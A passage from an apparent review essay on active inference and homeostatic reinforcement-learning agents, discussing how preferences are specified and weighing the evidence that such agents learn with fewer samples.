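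De Vries says that the cost function is the same for every problem, so nobody has to design it by hand each time. The formula for G is the same for every problem, but so is the formula for the return. The preferred distribution changes from task to task, and de Vries assumes that the practitioner specifies it. The long-term hope is that people will state only broad aims, such as the condition in which a cleaning robot should leave a room, while the agent learns the rest of its model. People would still have to specify details of that condition, such as whether a clean room may contain a broken plate.

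The agent can also learn some of its preferences from experience, but then somebody has to choose that experience. An agent that learns to prefer whatever it usually encounters could come to prefer chipped cups if most of the cups it encounters are chipped.

De Vries describes the engineering case as "largely unvalidated". Researchers have demonstrated most of the claimed advantages only in small experiments, and the software does not yet meet the standard engineers expect. Homeostatic agents have a similar record. Yoshida and colleagues cite systems that work from camera images, control many joints, and in one case run on a real robot, but the experiments on agents with several needs and on sharing food used very simple simulated worlds.

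### Evidence on sample efficiency

Dulberg and colleagues report that their modular agent had better sample efficiency. In their graphs, it reached stable levels first, while the single learner overshot its set points and took longer to settle. They don't report how many steps it saved. Because both agents had homeostatic rewards, the comparison shows a benefit from splitting the needs among modules but doesn't test whether homeostatic rewards themselves help. Testing that would require comparing a homeostatic reward with an external one on the same task.

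A homeostatic reward may not help at the start of learning. The reward is dense, since an agent's energy changes at every step, but a hungry agent that doesn't know where the food is loses about the same amount of energy whichever way it walks. Until its first meal, the reward guides it no better than a sparse reward for finding food. *CTCS-HRRL* mentions an attempt to speed up a homeostatic agent by switching between behaviours according to its internal state, so slow learning has been a concern for these agents too. Yoshida and colleagues suggest combining homeostatic rewards with curiosity to improve exploration.

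Yoshida and Man trained agents for 25,000 steps in a world with two actions, a million in the row of five squares, and 20 million on the open field. These budgets were fixed, so some agents may have learned sooner, but these figures are no evidence that agents with needs learn from unusually little experience.

Active inference could plausibly reduce the number of trials an agent needs, because its ambiguity term steers the agent towards informative observations. De Vries gives no benchmark comparison to show how large the reduction is. Byrnes's comparison between learner drivers and self-driving cars is about how well the brain learns. The proposals for rewards that respond to thoughts are meant to make agents safe rather than to speed up their learning.

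The clearest evidence that an internal reward can speed up learning is the bonus for varied actions that Sorg and colleagues gave their simulated bird. Their work is not one of these proposals, and the bonus is closer to curiosity than to hunger.
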